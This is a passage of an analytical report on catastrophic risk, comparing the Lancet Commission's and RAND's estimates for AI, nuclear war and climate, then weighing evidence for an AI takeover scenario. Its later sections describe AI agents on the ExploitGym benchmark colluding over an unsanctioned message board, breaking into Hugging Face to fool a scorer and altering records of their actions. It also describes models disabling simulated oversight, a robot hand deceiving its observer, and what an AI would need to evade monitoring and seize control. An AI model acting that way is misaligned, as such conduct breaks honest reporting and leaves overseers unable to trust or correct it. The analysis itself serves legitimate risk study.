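Cribb also gives the Commission's figures for climate change and war. If fossil fuel emissions keep growing, the world loses about 1.89 billion more DALYs by 2100 than it would with low emissions. Conventional wars kill 81 million people over the same period, mostly in Africa.

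Both figures need to be checked against the Commission's report, because Cribb's newsletter contains at least one mistake. He writes that the 15 major threats together will take away over a billion years of healthy life, but the Commission's threshold is a billion years for each threat. He also gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI without explaining how it relates to the 0.4% and 3%, so it is best ignored. The climate figure is at least consistent with the Commission's threshold.

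The figures for climate and war measure different things. The climate figure is the difference between two futures, so it leaves out the harm that warming would do even with low emissions. The war figure, which works out to about 1.1 million deaths a year, is a forecast of all war deaths, including those that no policy would prevent.

The Commission's estimate of the burden from climate change is surprisingly small, about a twelfth of that from obesity. One reason is that the estimate stops at the end of this century, and Murray says the largest effects of today's emissions will come in the next. Cribb adds that the Commission sees climate change as a possible cause of extinction after 2100. The estimate may also be small because it covers only extreme heat, air pollution, malnutrition, floods and storms. It leaves out wars and failing states, which are central to the chain of events that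 worries Kemp and colleagues in *Climate Endgame*. On the other hand, 1.89 billion could be too high if the Commission's high-emissions future resembles the old extreme paths that many climate researchers now consider implausible.

In June, Murray told Stanford Medicine that climate change was "not a catastrophic risk of the century". Four months later, the Commission listed it among its "major catastrophic threats". Murray seems to have meant that it wouldn't threaten human survival before 2100, and he wanted to reassure anxious young people. But he also said that it didn't seem possible for the world to run short of food this century. There is too little research to justify that confidence, since Kemp and colleagues found that hardly anyone had studied how several harvest failures at once would affect fragile countries.

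### Why the top two threats rest on opinion

Murray says the Commission couldn't build statistical models of malicious AI or nuclear war. Only two nuclear bombs have been used in war, both in 1945, and AI has not yet caused a major catastrophe. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary from the Washington think tank CSIS, called malicious AI a "wildcard" before the launch. The commissioners turned instead to estimates from subject experts, ordinary citizens and superforecasters, which varied widely. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the published odds for AI to the 2022 tournament.

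For nuclear war, the commissioners also used records of near misses, counting 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These records are of limited use for estimating the risk, because someone still has to judge how likely each close call was to end in war. Close calls happened about once every three years, and at that rate there would be roughly 25 more by 2100. If each has a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war is about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵). If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 2.5%.

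Forecasting obesity to 2100 takes judgment too, but researchers can compare the forecast with new data every year and correct it. Even if the Commission has overestimated the burden of obesity by a factor of two, the true burden would still be about six times that of climate change. The two groups of forecasters, however, differ by a factor of almost eight on extinction from AI, and no data will soon show which group is more accurate.

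The choice of top-level threats also depended on whose estimates were available. The Commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which could in theory cause extinction, because they are very unlikely this century. This fits the tournament, where superforecasters thought AI almost 90 times as likely as natural disasters to cause extinction.

The Commission's reason for leaving out "mirror life" is weaker. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and immune systems might have no defence against them. Nobody has made such an organism, and the Commission decided it was too early to put numbers on the danger. But nobody has made an unaligned artificial general intelligence either. The main difference seems to be that forecasters had already estimated the odds of extinction from AI, which doesn't show that mirror life is less dangerous.

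### Expected deaths from AI and war

Kanem said at the launch that all 17 threats amount to billions of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Any such figure for AI has to combine the probability of a catastrophe with the number of victims. Doing the same calculation in deaths shows how much the result depends on that probability.

According to Cribb, the Commission expects the world's population to peak at 9.5 billion in 2064. With that many people, the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction from AI equals 38 million expected deaths (9.5 billion × 0.004), less than half the 81 million forecast for conventional war. The specialists' 3% chance equals 285 million, about three and a half times the war forecast. Expected deaths from the two would be equal if the chance of extinction were about 0.85% (81 million ÷ 9.5 billion).

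In June, Murray said it probably didn't matter whether the risk of extinction from AI was 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these would be reason enough to take it seriously. That is a fair argument for taking the risk seriously, but anyone dividing a budget between preventing wars and making AI safe also needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.85%. One of the Commission's two figures is above 0.85% and the other is below it.

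The calculation leaves out AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone. The next table uses the tournament's forecasts to add some of them. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance, and experts a 12% chance, that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The table assumes that such a catastrophe, if it stops short of extinction, kills exactly a tenth, which is the minimum, so the totals are too low. The nuclear rows use the tournament's nuclear forecasts in the same way.

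| Expected deaths by 2100 | Superforecasters' odds | Experts' odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI, extinction only | 38 million | 285 million |
| AI, including smaller catastrophes | 54 million | 371 million |
| Nuclear war, extinction only | 7 million | 52 million |
| Nuclear war, including smaller catastrophes | 44 million | 123 million |
| Conventional war (the Commission's forecast) | 81 million | 81 million |

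At the superforecasters' odds, AI's total would match that of conventional war if its smaller catastrophes killed a little over a quarter of humanity on average. The nuclear total is even more sensitive to the assumed average death toll, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If a typical nuclear catastrophe killed 2 billion people, roughly what Xia and colleagues estimate for a war between India and Pakistan, the nuclear total would rise from 44 million to about 86 million, which is well above the 54 million for AI.

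The extinction figures are slightly too high because the population will be below 9.5 billion for most of the century. The wars in the Commission's forecast would kill people throughout the period, whereas superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the century's extinction risk from AI after 2050. A government that trusts the superforecasters and gives priority to the next 25 years would therefore have reason to give conventional war more weight than it has in the table.

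A rough comparison with the Commission's health threats is possible if we also assume that each death takes away 40 years of healthy life, so that extinction would amount to 380 billion DALYs, and that policy could remove the whole risk.

| Threat | Amenable burden (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Extinction from AI, at 3% | 11.4 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
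| Extinction from AI, at 0.4% | 1.5 |

An AI catastrophe would need a probability of about 0.5% to overtake climate change and about 6% to match obesity. So even someone who accepts the specialists' estimate of 3% could conclude that obesity deserves more attention, if only DALYs up to 2100 mattered.

A simple sum of DALYs would count human extinction as a benefit, because nobody is ill in a world without people. If humanity died out in 2050, the century's total would fall by about 164 billion DALYs, or 50 years at the baseline rate of about 3.3 billion a year. The estimate for education has a mild version of the same problem. Women with more schooling have fewer children, so part of the improvement comes from slower population growth, which leaves fewer people to fall ill.

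DALYs also ignore the generations that extinction would prevent. If those lives count at all, extinction is far worse than 9.5 billion separate deaths, and even 0.4% could outweigh everything else on the list. Murray mentions effective altruists who think thousands or millions of years ahead, and says the commissioners tried to listen to such concerns without getting "caught up too much in the overly Star Wars type stuff". The calculation stops at 2100, which makes extinction look more like an ordinary health problem than many philosophers would accept.

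The Commission names "human disempowerment" as a possible result of losing control of AI, but the measure counts it only if it damages people's health.

### Objections to the odds

No formal critique of the report seems to have appeared in the first weeks after publication, and hence no reply from the Commission. The odds for AI are the most obvious target for criticism. Anderson contrasts them with much higher estimates from people in the industry. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The tournament's specialists put it at less than a third of that for the whole period to 2100. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes well short of extinction.

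Before the launch, Murray told Stanford Medicine that experts and AI company employees always give higher odds than superforecasters, and that it would be "a grave error" to dismiss the risk. His comments explain why the Commission took AI seriously despite the superforecasters' low figure, but they don't help decide between 0.4% and 10%.

The Commission's odds were also four years old when it published them. AI had since improved much faster than either group expected. Even so, the broader panel that the tournament's organisers surveyed in 2026 gave lower odds of an AI catastrophe than the experts had in 2022.

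The review *Extinction of the human species* warns of "deep uncertainty" and methodological problems throughout this field of research. The Commission seems to share some of this concern. It concludes that AI and nuclear war could each cause immense harm, but with a probability "much less than one". According to Cribb, the Commission calls even this conclusion "tenuous".

The Commission recommends a permanent monitor of global threats, which would at least keep the figures up to date. CSIS describes it as a rolling annual review, and Murray would like it to report to bodies such as the G20, the United Nations and the Munich Security Conference. Yearly updates would probably make little difference to the estimate for obesity, which changes slowly. They would be much more useful for AI, where a forecast from 2022 predates major changes in the technology.

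## RAND's assessments for the United States

The Lancet Commission took its odds of extinction from a forecasting tournament. Two years earlier, researchers at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, had compared AI with nuclear war, climate change and three other threats. They declined to rank the six by probability, although the law that prompted their work called for probabilities.

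### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. A Senate bill of the same name, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2022), had proposed an interagency committee, but the final law gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must consult officials from across the government, but the Act gives the Secretary no new powers beyond coordinating the work.

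The Act is now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Under these definitions, an AI takeover that left everyone alive could be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

The U.S. Code requires a report within a year of the Act and another every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. For individual threats, Congress wanted such estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The Act names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies", but doesn't mention AI by name.

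The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. The assessment interprets "emerging technologies" as AI and covers synthetic biology under pandemics. The first report was due in December 2023, but Pielke wrote in *Global Existential Risks* on 13 November 2024 that the department had published the assessment two weeks earlier.

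### Six threats and no ranking

Willis and colleagues reviewed published research and asked the same questions about each threat: what causes it, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is and whether the risk will change over the next decade. The harms they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and "reduced human capability". The last draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of human well-being, which includes bodily health and control over one's environment. A takeover that left everyone healthy would therefore still count as harm, though it would not add to a total of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

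RAND wanted people with different ethical views to be able to use its assessment. A utilitarian might count the 80 trillion people who could live in the future, and so value even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction above almost everything else. Others would prioritize people who are already suffering.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", according to its catalogue entry. Willis and colleagues explain that there is too little evidence for most of the six threats it covers. AI is new, supereruptions are very rare, and scientists understand extreme climate change poorly. The researchers would also have little confidence in the results of an expert survey. The threats arise in very different ways, too. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, for example, but can't predict a frightened president's decisions that way.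 Willis and colleagues argue that comparing the threats by probability would therefore be more misleading than informative.

RAND researchers trace how each threat could unfold and look for points where governments could intervene. One example is a solar storm that threatens the electricity grid. Engineers could shield equipment or shut it down when a warning comes, while governments could stockpile transformers and food. Each of these measures would help even if nobody knew the odds of a storm.

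The assessment gives rates where good records exist and quotes other people's estimates for nuclear war. The table converts some of these figures to the 30-year period in the Act, assuming the yearly chance stays the same.

| Event | Rate in the assessment | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supereruption | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
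| Nuclear war, as estimated by the mathematician Martin Hellman | About 1% a year (range 0.3% to 3%) | 26% (range 9% to 60%) |
| AI catastrophe | None | None |

The table's nuclear row shows why RAND hesitated. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at only 0.83%, and its experts put it at 3.4%. Catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which a large nuclear war might not cause, but that probably explains only part of the gap. The assessment also lists Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war as 0.01%, a tenth of the figure in *The Precipice*.

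The reasons for avoiding a ranking are good, but without one, officials dividing a budget between asteroids and AI will use their own unstated guesses. The assessment also leaves out the combined 30-year estimate, which Congress had requested without an exception for cases where it wasn't feasible.

Over the next ten years, Willis and colleagues expect the risk from supervolcanoes to stay constant and the risk from asteroids and comets to stay constant or fall, because astronomers are getting better at detecting and deflecting them. They expect the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics to rise. Their table also lists the risk from AI as rising, but they write in the text that the uncertainty is too great to judge the change with any confidence.

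### AI beside nuclear war and climate change

The next table compares what the assessment concludes about the three threats.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society and might disempower people | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and possibly billions of indirect ones | Deaths, damaged ecosystems and slower economic growth |
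| Likelihood | "Deeply uncertain" | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | 2 °C of warming is likely, and more than 4 °C has a chance below 1% |
| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Recovery measures | "Not applicable" | Stocks of food and medicine, and plans to keep government running | Expansion of existing measures |

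Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as a risk amplifier because, unlike a warhead or a volcano, it has no physical effect of its own and can do harm only through something else. They compare it to "pouring gas on a fire". People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or it could fail inside a system that society depends on.

One kind of failure comes from a badly specified goal. In an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a robot hand was rewarded whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing to the observer. Another kind appears when conditions change after training, as with the agent that kept going to the coin's old position. Both are hard to correct when nobody can follow the system's reasoning. RAND's researchers add that retraining a model to stop lying may only teach it to lie better.

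RAND researchers describe three ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war. A system connected to nuclear command could cause an unintended launch, which they think is the least likely of the three. It could also give a leader a false warning that an attack was under way. Or a government could start a war because it trusted its sensors and AI enough to expect that a surprise attack would destroy all of an enemy's weapons.

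AI could also damage the environment, for instance by maximising harvests without counting the value of the forests it cleared. Willis and colleagues think AI is about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as people are to cause one themselves, "which seems high as it is". This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they describe 2 °C of warming as catastrophic for some regions but not globally and put the chance of more than 4 °C below 1%. Hausfather's much higher figure for passing 4 °C covers the period to 2150, and a 30-year assessment will miss most of climate change's worst effects.

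The assessment is clearer about whether nuclear war could cause extinction than about how likely such a war is. It considers an attack on every city of at least 10 million people, with each city hit by 50 bombs about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In the worst case, this would put up to 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, compared with between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes from the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. If only 6% of the soot rose high enough, as in the fire modelling by Reisner and colleagues, the total would be below 10 million tonnes. Attacks on every city of more than a million people could reach the asteroid's range under worst-case assumptions, but the researchers find it implausible that all of those cities would burn that badly.

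In its assessment, RAND concludes that existing nuclear arsenals are unlikely to cause human extinction, and that a country would have to build and use its weapons for that purpose. However, the assessment's summary table says that ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in extinction.

There is no comparable calculation for AI, so Willis and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers instead. In 2022, the median estimate among 559 respondents was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. The median was also 5% in 2016, but it was 2% in a similar survey in 2019. The assessment uses these surveys to show what AI researchers believe and doesn't adopt any of the figures.

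RAND lists recovery as "not applicable" for AI, on the grounds that there are too many unknown ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. This doesn't fit the idea of AI as an amplifier. If AI does its damage by setting off wars and pandemics, the same stocks of food and medicine would help as after any other war or pandemic. Recovery is a separate problem only if AI is also a threat in its own right.

### The short passage on takeover

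The assessment briefly treats AI as a separate threat. A chart of the threats plots "unaligned artificial general intelligence" apart from AI's effects on existing risks, and one passage discusses "global human disempowerment". Willis and colleagues accept that a highly capable system might have harmful goals and be hard to control. They consider the likelihood over a century unknowable and find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They describe such scenarios as thought exercises.

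RAND asks what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe, even if people had lost control of it. The question is fair when the harm is deaths, but RAND's list of harms also includes damage to government and the loss of people's control over their environment. An AI system that permanently ran a society could therefore meet RAND's definition without doing anything further.

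The other problem is treating weak evidence as reassuring. In their chapter on method, Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean that the event is improbable. If the evidence is too poor to support a probability of AI takeover, it is also too poor to support much confidence that takeover won't happen within 30 years.

For threats as uncertain as AI takeover, Willis and colleagues recommend testing plans against a wide range of plausible scenarios and choosing measures that work in many of them. CFG uses its five AI futures in this way. A takeover scenario would have suited this approach, though a defender of the assessment could argue that emergency planners need something definite to plan for, and that in 2024 nobody could describe a takeover in as much detail as a nuclear attack.

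### Three ways AI might try to kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, in May 2025. Lathrop had worked on the AI chapter of the 2024 assessment and Moon on the nuclear chapter. Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and writes that pandemics and nuclear war worry him more than "AI doom".

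The three researchers hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They had good reason to expect to fail, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate.

RAND judged nuclear war the route least likely to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system fired every existing warhead, the blasts, fallout and cooling would probably leave survivors, as the 2024 assessment had also concluded.

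ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the study as finding pandemics a bigger threat than the other two routes. Survivors would again make extinction difficult for the AI system to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave about 800,000, which is 160 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. The system would have to find and kill most of them, including people who had isolated themselves as soon as the outbreak began.

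ConsumerAffairs also calls climate change an unlikely route, which is right for ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, since people could move towards the poles. Vermeer and his colleagues took deliberate warming more seriously. An AI system could, in principle, make the whole Earth uninhabitable by secretly arranging industrial-scale production of much stronger greenhouse gases, though it would have to evade international monitoring.

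The study therefore found extinction immensely difficult to bring about but could not rule it out. An AI system would need four things:

- an objective that involves killing everyone;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) puts more weight on human choices. According to its summary, AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

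### War and climate as tools

Most of the studies covered so far treat AI, war and climate change as separate risks and compare how likely or deadly they are. In this study, an AI system uses war and climate change as weapons, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI is worse than nuclear war, and counting deaths by cause would again risk counting them twice. The 2024 assessment describes a different relationship, in which AI makes a human war or a human mistake more likely.

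The study is also relevant to why the tournament's forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. The warheads are the same whether an AI or humans fire them, so the difference in extinction risk would have to come from what happens to the survivors.

The study is better evidence on whether AI could cause extinction than on whether people are safe from it. It examines three known methods, and an AI more capable than any human scientist might find a fourth. An AI that controlled all three could also combine them, so that the survivors of a disease would face a failing climate. Neither point shows that extinction is likely, but both make the failure of a single method less reassuring.

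The requirement of a deadly objective is also easier to meet than it sounds. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people only because they are in the way of its expansion, and by then it meets the other three requirements.

### The four requirements in late 2026

A takeover requires less than extinction does. The table applies the study's four requirements to both, using evidence from earlier sections.

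| Requirement for extinction | Does a takeover need it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that involves killing everyone | No, a goal that conflicts with human control is enough | Systems have learned wrong goals in experiments |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, or control of the people who run them | Armies already use AI to advise commanders |
| Persuasion and concealment | Yes, unless people hand over control willingly | In tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it |
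| Survival without people | No, since people could go on maintaining it | Power stations, chip factories and data centres still need human workers |

The last requirement is the strongest reason to think that no AI system could have caused extinction in 2026. A system that killed its maintenance workers would soon stop running. Robots could remove the dependence on human workers, as they do in *AI 2027*. This dependence offers much less protection against takeover, because an AI system that ran a country could pay engineers to keep the power on.

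The 2024 conclusion about the next 30 years has held up less well. Willis and colleagues could reasonably leave open whether AI progress would slow as developers ran short of data and computing power, but METR's findings at Anthropic have since pointed to faster progress. Those findings make it hard to dismiss a takeover by 2054 as a purely philosophical question, though they don't prove that one is coming.

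RAND researchers have kept working on the problem, including Geist and Moon, who both worked on the nuclear chapter in 2024. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of risk from AI. Such indicators could help with the shortage of evidence because researchers can track them without first agreeing on the odds of disaster. A RAND newsletter also presents an article by RAND researchers on six ways AI could cause a major conflict but, according to the article's title, "probably won't".

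### What the law requires next

The assessment was meant to be a first step. The Act also requires the Secretary to add a strategy for catastrophes to the federal government's emergency plans, covering how to meet people's basic needs. Within a year of that addition, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy, and within another year the Secretary must report to Congress on the results. The U.S. Code sets no date for adding the strategy, so neither deadline starts to run until that happens.

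The strategy must assume that a disaster has knocked out power, transport, communications, health care and water, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are busy with a conflict or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions suit a nuclear war or a supereruption but fit an AI takeover poorly, because power and communications might still work but no longer be under human control. Food stocks and help from neighbouring states would be of little use against that loss of control.

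The law still required these reports in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*. The first was due in December 2023, and the next is due in December 2033. A ten-year cycle is adequate for supervolcanoes, but if the AI Futures Project is right, the next report will come about six years after AI has surpassed the best human AI researchers.

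## Arguments for and against including a takeover branch

RAND's researchers found no compelling evidence in 2024 that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, and *AI 2027* built its plot on exactly that. The case for giving takeover a branch of its own has four premises:

1. AI systems will become capable enough to take control of critical functions.
2. Some of them will pursue goals their makers did not intend.
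3. People will give them access to critical functions.
4. People's attempts to correct the problem will fail.

A forecaster has to estimate how likely all four are together, while the designer of a scenario exercise needs only to show that none of them is far-fetched. Two events in 2026 are relevant here. In July, AI agents broke into a real company, and in December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two models had broken into its best-defended simulated network.

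### Capability

AISI builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which imitated a small, weakly defended firm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this network took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models.

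| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use, where the safeguards are on. For a takeover scenario, the missing safeguards may matter less than the missing security team, because the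 scenario already assumes a system that doesn't behave as its makers intended. A real company could still notice the intruder and disconnect its machines.

Testers also disagree about how far the skill extends. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation by Irregular, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but AISI thinks its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for instance, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The two testers presumably meant different things by "hardened".

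A broader objection is that AI progress will slow before systems become dangerous. Thorstad argues that predictions of runaway machine intelligence assume sustained rapid growth, even though hardware improves more slowly than it used to, research yields less for the same effort, and physics limits how small transistors can get. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) highlight this argument in their review of 81 papers on AI and existential risk, published in *AI and Ethics*.

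This is a good objection to the claim Thorstad rejects, that a machine could exceed people in intelligence as much as people exceed mice. But a takeover may require much less intelligence than that. AI models went from breaking into a weakly defended network to breaking into a hardened one in eight months, so any slowdown in progress had not reached this skill by the end of 2026. Breaking into a network is still a small part of controlling a society, and AISI did not test whether a model could keep control for months, run a power grid or win over the grid's workers.

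### Goals

The July attack is relevant to whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, unlike AISI's test, in which the models did what the testers wanted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

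OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents ended up sharing an unsanctioned message board.

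Within hours, the agents could produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they began a large joint effort to fool it. About 700 of them took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never turned on the check they were worried about.

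The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. This is much stronger evidence of unintended goals than the behaviour of a game-playing agent that runs to the wrong place for a coin. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot".

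The best objection is that the agents were pursuing a very narrow goal, a good score, rather than control of a country. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. This may well be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because people who argue that AI could take over usually also expect it to seek control as a means to some other goal.

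The attack does not show whether such behaviour would last. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Individual runs ended after a limited time, but the joint project continued as new agents joined. The agent that founded the message board handed over to a successor, which sent about a tenth of all work assignments during the periods when it was active. The project had some continuity over five days, but a takeover would need continuity over years.

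### Access

Neither event tested whether people will give AI systems access to critical functions. AISI supplied a simulated network. Hugging Face gave the agents no access, but they took it anyway, which suggests that the premise that people will give AI systems access is too narrow. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means.

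The better evidence for including a takeover branch comes from ordinary business and military practice. Armies already take advice from AI, and *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations admit they don't fully oversee the accounts used by AI agents and other AI tools. Cyber defence may add to the pressure to give AI more control. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An obvious response is to give defensive systems more freedom to act, which would put AI in control of the networks it protects.

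On the other side, an assistant with a poorly supervised account has far less control than a system that runs the electricity supply. People can also revoke access, and they are probably more careful with power stations than with calendars. The survey doesn't show how many of the accounts give access to critical systems. This premise depends on decisions that governments and companies haven't made yet, so a laboratory test can't settle it.

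### Correction

Some of the July agents tried to mislead the scorer that would check their work. METR found altered records of the agents' actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, though all the changes it saw were small. OpenAI says that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. METR did not examine either event.

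The investigation also bears on whether people can correct AI systems. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". If people need AI to find out what other AI systems have done, they can no longer fully check the result themselves.

But people did stop the attack on Hugging Face when the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents hadn't tried to disguise their reasoning, so investigators could read it, and the tampering was aimed at an automatic scorer, not at people. OpenAI says its precautions for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring everything its agents do, as well as their reasoning, and running an alignment test that can block a model from internal use.

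The takeover premise requires every attempt at correction to fail, even after people understand the problem, which is much more than a slow response. No past incident could demonstrate this, because people who had permanently lost control couldn't publish a report and tighten the rules. Successful corrections are therefore somewhat reassuring, but less than they seem, since the systems corrected so far were weaker than those in the scenario.

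| Premise | July attack | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents broke into a real company | Models broke into a hardened network under favourable conditions |
| Unintended goals | Strong evidence, for a narrow goal | No evidence, since the models did as the testers wanted |
| Access to critical functions | No evidence, since the agents took access nobody had offered | No evidence, since the testers supplied the network |
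| Failed correction | Agents altered some records but lost access within days | No evidence, since nobody tried to stop the models |

The events therefore support the premises about capability and goals much better than those about access and correction. The events also involved different systems. The July agents had the wrong goals, the December models had the greater skill, and OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

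### Is dangerous AI inevitable?

Some critics object to the word "will" in the premises. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) accuse much of the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances regardless of what people decide. Kemp was also the lead author of *Climate Endgame*.

The belief that technology is inevitable has been traced to Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, unless technological development stops altogether, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. In a subtler version, military and economic competition guarantees that somebody will build any technology that offers a large strategic advantage. In both versions, people can choose only the order in which technologies arrive, so researchers recommend building protective ones first, such as AI with the right goals.

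Cremer and Kemp object that nobody has explained why managing the order of inventions around the world should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They point out that Toby Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the century but recommends research into aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping development. Their main historical example is weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research.

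Weather modification is a weak precedent for AI because it was never the basis of a large and profitable industry. The criticism still applies to any scenario in which dangerous systems simply appear. A takeover branch should include decisions that could have prevented the takeover, as *AI 2027* does with its committee vote. Otherwise, readers may conclude that nothing can be done, and that belief would make the scenario more likely.

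### One threat at a time

Cremer and Kemp also criticise the habit of taking one threat at a time and asking whether it could kill everyone. A field that searches for a single deadly hazard, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". They think this approach favours threats about which little is known. Researchers have measured many effects of climate change and can argue that each falls short of extinction. There are few measurements for AI, so it is easier to give a complete account of how it could cause extinction.

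Some researchers prefer to ask how much a process adds to the overall risk in a particular state of the world. Climate scientists divide risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. For AI takeover, the hazard would be a system with the wrong goals, and exposure would be the number of critical functions connected to it. Vulnerability would depend on how well a ministry or power company could manage without AI. A government could measure exposure and vulnerability now, without first settling whether AI could kill everyone.

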